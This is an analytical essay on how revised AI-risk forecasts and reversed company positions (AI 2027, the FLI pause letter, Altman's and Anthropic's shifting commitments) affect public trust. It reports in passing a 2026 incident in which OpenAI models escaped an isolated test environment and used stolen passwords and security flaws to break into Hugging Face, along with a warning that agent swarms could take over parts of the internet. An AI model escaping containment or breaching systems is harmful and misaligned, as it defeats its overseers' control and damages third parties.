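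In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the AI 2027 model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He had never adopted the model's output as his own forecast. In April its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland published a median of 2030 to allow for the chance that the model was wrong.

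The model that replaced it had the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the new model had 33 parameters and that one of them, which controls whether growth is superexponential, could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. By August, Lifland and colleagues themselves listed this problem among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons and gave more weight to their new method.

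Correcting the model publicly is evidence of the authors' honesty, but the need for corrections counts somewhat against their competence as modellers. The corrections also make the retreat harder to interpret, because an outsider who saw Lifland's date move by two years in July could not tell how much of the change came from slower AI progress and how much from a better model.

### "Doom delayed"

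On 31 December 2025 the project published its new model, and within weeks news outlets were reporting that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Inc.'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The Daily Mirror's was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

The forecasts had changed little that month. The Irish Examiner quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", which he had posted on X in November. Between November and January, his AGI median moved later by less than a year, and Lifland's did not move later. Readers therefore saw a year of gradual revisions reported as a single event.

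The Guardian also reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. But the Guardian and others had mistaken Lifland's default settings for Kokotajlo's view, and Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029. A reader comparing the title's 2027 with 2034 would see a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since publication.

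In its reply, the AI Futures Project said it had never been confident of AGI in 2027 and had done its best to say so. But it conceded that comparing its old and new forecasts was "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. It had already added a note to the scenario in November explaining that 2027 was the mode, but that was more than seven months after publication, too late for most people who read the scenario in its first weeks. The team also wrote to the newspapers, but only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

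Both sides have a point about the title. The authors had published their uncertainty where a journalist could have found it. But they chose a title that a hurried reader would take as a prediction, and they benefited from the attention it brought.

Sriram Krishnan and Gary Marcus both objected that the title had hidden this uncertainty. Krishnan had some reason to feel misled if he had believed the title and only later learned about the distribution, although his anger is known mainly through Marcus's account. Marcus himself could hardly have been misled, because the team had sent him the full draft and its supporting research before publication, and he dismissed the scenario as a "work of fiction". He may still be right about how the title affected other people.

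### Coverage of the escalation

News outlets in several countries picked up the January story. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026) reported that the expert had changed his mind. Croatia's tportal ran *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?"), and Bulgaria's Dnes.bg ran *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("Humanity's destruction by AI is postponed"). All three repeated the Guardian's reporting, and the Irish Examiner's article was nearly identical to the Guardian's. The number of headlines therefore overstates how many journalists independently decided that the retreat was important.

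The April shift to earlier dates received less prominent coverage. For example, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) appeared on a small website about AI tools. It gave both authors' old and new medians and defined automated coding, so its readers got a more accurate account of the change than Guardian readers had in January.

Larger outlets covered the November escalation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with Kokotajlo saying he was "scared, sad, and angry" because the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), published by the military news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

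These examples are too few to establish that newspapers prefer stories about failed predictions to stories about revised forecasts. The three stories also differed in ways other than the direction of the change. The January story was entirely about Kokotajlo. In November he was one of several alarmed experts, and the main news was METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared while much of the American press was occupied with the midterm elections. A fair comparison would count the articles published after each update, excluding copies of the same story, and measure how each article described the forecasters.

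Most doubts about the November escalation concerned its evidence. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was herself alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Readers who cannot see the data have to rely more on the reputations of METR, Anthropic and the forecasters, so a record of earlier reversals could matter more.

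Zvi thought many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, given what AI companies were already saying about their pace of development, and he worried that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On this view, a forecaster can lose standing by escalating too late as well as by having been too alarmed before.

### What the retreat cost Kokotajlo

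Nobody appears to have measured trust in Kokotajlo before and after January 2026, so the size of any loss is unknown. The retreat clearly did not end his career as a public forecaster. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In November, Mother Jones counted him among the "most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A senator may invite a witness for supporting the senator's position, regardless of the witness's record. By September, Kokotajlo had already moved his dates earlier again and AI companies were issuing their own warnings, so demand for people like him may have risen even if many listeners trusted him less. He might have had more influence if he had never moved his dates later, or if the title "AI 2027" had not contained a year.

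How expert opponents treated Kokotajlo is slightly more informative. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with much longer timelines. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on a lot. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, yet he agreed with Kokotajlo that society needed a plan for how AI might transform the world. Naam, who thinks the project's charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, wrote that forecasters and evaluators such as the AI Futures Project and METR had in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

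Both men study forecasts, however, so their respect is weak evidence of what newspaper readers or officials thought, and Krishnan is only one official. The claim that the retreat weakened public support for action on AI rests on commentary alone, as does the opposite claim that frequent revisions earned the project more trust.

The project has also graded its own predictions, which gives critics a better basis for judging it than its shifting dates. In August it estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. It acknowledged that China had not combined its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario had expected. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. The grades would be more persuasive if they came from outsiders.

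### Reconsidering in 2028

People who expect AGI soon could promise to reconsider in 2028 if it has not arrived. Critics could then hold them to account on a set date, and the forecasters would have a reason to state beforehand what would change their minds, much as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended after the swine flu programme.

The project already has bets that come due that year. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which Alexander considered remarkably accurate. The project wins $800 if the new scenario is at least as accurate and loses $100 otherwise, so it needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even. Yet when they announced the bet, Kokotajlo and colleagues joked that they were "basically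 giving money away to Jan". Even allowing for the joke, that is a surprisingly modest view of a scenario whose stated goal was predictive accuracy.

One objection to a 2028 deadline is that missing it would settle less than people expect. According to Patel, Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% to AI more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Suppose a listener trusts both equally and treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If 2028 ends without such AI, the probability that Kokotajlo had the better forecast is

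0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 38%

The listener should lean towards Erdil, but not heavily. If the AI arrives in time, the same calculation gives Kokotajlo 71%. Lifland's median for AGI was still around 2033 in the spring of 2026, so he would have expected 2028 to pass without AGI. That outcome would count against him only to the extent that he has since committed to an earlier date.

The promise would also have to name a milestone, because automated coding could arrive in 2028 without AGI and each side would then claim that the result supported it. Since August 2026, the project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would void the test. The authors adopted this assumption after realising that they had never been clear about it and that some of them had been assuming different things. They could make a later appeal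 to it look less like an excuse by saying now how large a slowdown would count.

A fixed date can also distort planning. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. A campaign that treated 2028 as its last chance would have no such fallback. If it promised to stand down after a quiet 2028 and the danger then appeared in 2030, it would have to escalate again after telling its audience to relax. It could avoid most of that risk by promising to revise its forecast and publish the reasons, without promising to drop its demand for precautions. But that would satisfy fewer critics, since many object to the precautions more than to the dates.

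## AI companies and campaigners that changed their message, 2023 to 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed a forecast, but AI companies and the people who campaign against them have more often changed what they ask governments to do or what they promise to do themselves.

| Date | Speaker | Message | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of the most powerful models for six months | New demand |
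| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | License the most powerful models | New demand |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Demand withdrawn |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more promise to pause alone | Commitment dropped |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Develop ways to slow AI down if necessary | New demand |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down, because serious danger may be months away | Higher risk estimate, new demand, new commitment |
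| September 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down, with outside evaluators | New demand, new commitment |

Of these messages, only Amodei's clearly included a higher estimate of the danger. For most of the others, the audience had to guess whether the speaker had become more or less worried.

### A pause that few signatories expected

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

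The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but it gave no date or probability. The organisers came closer to a forecast in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where they assumed that AGI was possible "sooner than many expected" but added that they might be wrong. The companies did not pause, but the six months that passed without a catastrophe did not contradict any prediction the organisers had made. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

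For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI training, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about extinction.

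The sample was small and self-selected, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed. But the respondents were some of the experts whose names had given the letter its authority, and their answers suggest that the letter was weaker evidence of expert alarm about extinction than it appeared. The Institute acknowledged within days that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, although they had all signed the same text.

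Signatories of the 2023 letter had different concerns, which makes later reversals harder to identify. A signatory who was worried about misinformation in 2023 and now calls extinction far-fetched has not changed his mind, but people who remember the letter may think he has. Gary Marcus signed it and later became one of the harshest critics of people who say AGI is near. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who feared that the public alarm had come too early, also signed it.

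### Altman on government approval

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter calling for a pause for missing most of the technical detail about where one was needed. But in May 2023 he proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which said the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above a crucial threshold.

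The proposal seems to have improved Altman's standing with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, after Donald Trump had taken office again, and said that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he also saw no need for the government's standards institute to set AI standards, though he thought it could be helpful. He still favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called his testimony a striking reversal, because a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation two years earlier.

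Altman had reversed his demand for government approval, but the audience could not tell whether his view of the danger had changed as well. He may have become less worried about AI, or he may have decided that government approval would put the United States at too great a disadvantage in its competition with China. His opening statement did not help settle this, because he spoke about American innovation, data centres and abundant energy and gave no estimate of the danger.

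A less flattering explanation is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. That was the main guess of the commentator Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, though Wildeford had no direct evidence of Altman's motives. Altman did not explain why he had changed his mind, so people were free to supply their own reasons. The experiments on presidents suggest that a reversal does most damage when it is left unexplained.

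### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic went beyond asking for rules and published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

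In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its AI safety policy. It confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it made the change because its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For instance, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

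After the swine flu programme, Neustadt and Fineberg advised agreeing on a trigger beforehand, but this advice is hard to apply when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had set a threshold in advance and then could not tell whether its models had crossed it. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrive before such trials end. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but thought its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

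None of these reasons implies that AI had become less dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends strict safeguards, but for the whole industry. The company argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

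Some people probably learned only then how weak the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions even said that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the post conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". As with the title of *AI 2027*, the qualification was public, but the simpler message reached more people.

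Zvi credited Anthropic for its openness, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and much more than changing the policy just before a release. This openness is a reason to think the company more honest than if it had been caught breaking the commitment, but not a reason to rely on its next promise. Levy and colleagues similarly found that people could see a president's change of course as competent and still find the president's promises less believable.

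Anthropic's next promises were weaker. It said it would publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but that the goals were not "hard commitments". It would also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A company is less likely to break weaker promises, but governments and rivals can rely on them less when making their own decisions.

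### Support for slowing down

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and reached the internet. They used stolen passwords and a chain of security flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman compared the incident to science fiction and said no earlier incident had affected him so strongly, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. He now accepted that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

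That month 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing AI development if that became necessary. This was a more modest demand than the 2023 letter's, because they wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. But the signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported them.

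In January 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted governments to begin with laws requiring AI companies to be transparent about their safety practices, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He went further on 12 September, when he asked the whole industry to slow down in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

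*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) quotes the Anthropic CEO's main reason for the call. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps.

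Anthropic's positions in February and September were compatible, although the second might have looked like another reversal. In February the company said that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and in September it asked everyone to slow down together. But it had already withdrawn a promise when circumstances changed, so people had reason to ask how long the new one would last. Outside evaluators working inside the company should at least make a broken promise easier to detect, since their job includes checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety measures.

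Altman told OpenAI's staff on 11 September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report. The next day he wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and promised evaluators the same access. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

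In July 2026 OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of AI models and preferred checks by independent industry bodies. In early September Sam Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That review was voluntary, whereas the approval he had called disastrous in 2025 would have been compulsory. By 14 September he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). This was closer to what he had wanted in 2023, but he did not ask for licences.

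Altman's 2026 change should have been easier to defend than the one in 2025 because, like the CDC when the Delta variant arrived, he could point to something that had visibly changed since his last statement. A sceptic could still ask why it took a break-in by his own company's models to persuade him when he had warned the Senate about the technology three years earlier.

Amodei's warning was also more specific than most. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says he thought that without a slowdown, AI might within six to 12 months be able to coordinate swarms of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that could take over parts of the internet. That period runs from March to September 2027. If nothing like this has appeared by then, he can reply that he said "might", that he was describing what AI could do rather than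 predicting an attack, or that the companies did slow down. Each reply could be fair, but together they make the warning almost impossible to prove wrong. The public may judge it more simply. The one-line summary of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that swarms could take over the internet as soon as six months from now, and doesn't mention that the warning assumed no slowdown.

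### Coxon's warning

Four days before Amodei's essay, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%.

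The warning set off a frenzied public debate, although Prospect pointed out that its claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar claims in a 2014 book, the physicist Stephen Hawking had repeated them for years, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. These earlier warnings had apparently not used up the public's patience, since another one from a junior researcher still drew so much attention.

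This is some evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, but Coxon's warning differed from earlier ones in ways that would have attracted attention anyway. It came less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. He had worked at both companies he accused, and he quit his job to make the accusation. Within a week the heads of both companies had also called for a slowdown, which made it much harder to dismiss the subject as an outsiders' obsession. Prospect suggests that people were already growing uneasy about the pace of AI and its effects on their lives, and that his posts may have been the final straw.

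A rough calculation shows how little the episode should change a reader's mind. Suppose she gives even odds to the theory that earlier warnings had exhausted the audience. If it is true, she thinks the summer's events and Coxon's position would still have produced wide attention half the time. If it is false, she thinks the chance was 70%. After seeing the attention he received, she should lower the probability of the theory to

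0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 42%

These figures are invented, but the episode could be strong evidence only if it would have been very unlikely to get wide attention from a tired audience. That is hard to believe, because models had broken into another company.

Part of the audience may also never have heard the earlier warnings. Geoffrey Hinton had been warning publicly about AI since 2023, but when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Someone who reacts to his estimate as news had probably not been keeping track of three years of alarms that came to nothing. Coxon may therefore have benefited more from the public's inattention to those alarms than from its patience with them.

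Attention is also poor evidence of belief, and even poorer evidence of compliance. Coxon may not have caused the companies' promises, even though they followed within days. Altman had already said in July that he was open to slowing down, and Bloomberg connected his position with the summer's incidents. According to the Brazilian report, the resignations of safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increased the pressure on both companies. That is plausible, but nobody can say what the companies would have done if Coxon had left quietly.

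The coverage may also lead some readers to think in 2030 that Hubinger's forecast has expired, when it will have six years left. The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the next football World Cup, in 2030. This appears to combine Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade with Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over those years, about 4% would fall before the World Cup.

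### Wrong or self-interested

In reply, some sceptics questioned the competence of people who warn about AI, saying they had been wrong before, while others questioned their honesty, saying they had something to sell. Answering each objection would require different evidence.

Six months before Coxon resigned, the essayist Casey Mock made the broadest version of the charge of past error, writing that the forecasts of the "doomer community" had been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus quotes him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock's main complaint is that forecasters treat politics as stable and officials as predictable, and so could not foresee how an impulsive government would react to being told that AI would decide history. That is a serious criticism of scenarios as detailed as *AI 2027*. Judging the whole field, however, would require a list of predictions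 with their dates and probabilities, which the passage Marcus quotes does not include.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a more careful version of the argument to the Irish Times. She compared two forecasts. In 2023, nine experts put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 highly accurate forecasters and other experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. She thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but her main point is that the disagreement shows "we are clueless". The two estimates cover different periods and outcomes, which explains some of the gap, though hardly all of it. This uncertainty is a poor reason for reassurance, because a government that can't tell which estimate is right and averages the two still faces a large risk.

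People who reassured the public have made mistakes too. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple errors, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Later models overcame those errors. Alexander is not neutral, however, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Marcus wrote in the summer of 2025 that he could hardly find any domain in which language models truly acted autonomously. A year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. These mistakes weaken the argument that AI will soon stop improving, but they do not show that it will become catastrophic.

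The charge of self-interest was more common in September. In a reply to Coxon's thread, the technology critic Paris Marx warned against treating the industry as the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading. Véliz thought some people's forecasts of doom might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". Such critics can cite his September essay, because it also says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

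Leading AI companies can also gain from a slowdown, because an agreement among them could protect them from smaller rivals. Altman recognised this in July, when he said the hard part was finding a mechanism that would not close the market or look like collusion. Amodei wanted the US government to exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), but in September Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. TechCrunch noted another reason for suspicion. After a Chinese company released its powerful Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight said that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. People could then wonder whether a warning about freely available models was motivated by safety or revenue.

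Critics thought Altman was serving his company both when he opposed government approval in 2025 and when he supported slowing down in 2026. A commercial motive that fits both positions cannot show which one is false, but it does give people a good reason not to take his word for either. Actions he takes at his own expense are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, and Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety as part of the work still to do. Those decisions would be expensive if they were only advertising, but outsiders do not know how much they cost or what else influenced them.

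The charge fits Coxon least well, since he had left the company he was accusing. Prospect avoids this problem by allowing that people in the industry may be sincere. It argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. On this view, the audience is wrong to assume that people who build AI also know what it will do to society. The linguist Emily Bender similarly objected to how journalists were deciding who counted as an expert. Her criticism is also about competence, and it is reasonable, because skill at training models does not make someone good at forecasting politics or war. But insiders see unreleased models and safety incidents before anyone else, so their evidence deserves some weight even if their forecasts do not.

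Marcus thinks the campaigners were mostly well-meaning but mistaken, and that the companies profited from their mistake. He argues that by insisting AGI was near, campaigners gave the companies free publicity, helped make them rich and persuaded the White House that their models were vital to national survival. He partly blames this for the pressure that Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, put on Anthropic to allow uses it had refused. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

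His account is possible, but no comparison supports it. Investors could see hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, and governments were likely to want a promising military technology whether or not anyone warned about it. If he is right, however, a false alarm would unfairly hurt campaigners, who would lose the public's trust, while the companies would keep the money the alarm brought them. If Kreps and Kriner's finding about unexpected critics carries over to AI, his criticism may also hurt campaigners more than most criticism does, because he signed the pause letter and still thinks society should work much harder on AI safety.

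### Concern and trust

Marcus, Véliz and Prospect's writer all distrust warnings of imminent doom, but none of them thinks AI is safe. Prospect calls the risks "very real" and lists disinformation, lost jobs and attacks on essential internet services. Concern about AI and trust in the people who warn about it can therefore move in opposite directions, and a survey that measures only concern may miss a large loss of credibility.

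In a hypothetical survey, 50% of people are worried about AI and 40% trust what AI companies say about its dangers. In a second survey three years later, 70% are worried and only 30% trust the companies. At least 40% of people in the second survey must be both worried and distrustful, because 70% are worried and 70% do not trust the companies. The rise in concern would not prove that campaigners' warnings worked, since an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in could have made people both more worried about AI and less trusting of the companies.

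The wording of such a survey would matter a lot, because the experts who signed the 2023 letter shared a general concern about AI but disagreed about whether the problem was extinction, fraud or unemployment. A question about "concern" would have counted them all together. Surveys would also need to ask separately about researchers, companies and campaign groups, because one group's reversal could raise trust in another. When Altman accepted in 2026 that AI might have to slow down, some people may have trusted OpenAI less for resisting the idea and the 2023 letter's writers more for proposing it.

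Even a carefully worded survey, repeated before and after September 2026, could not isolate the effect of a reversal, because Coxon's resignation, Hinton's interview, Amodei's essay and Altman's reply all came within five days. Researchers could test how Altman's record affects his credibility by reminding a random half of participants of his 2025 testimony, then asking all of them whether they believe his support for slowing down is sincere.
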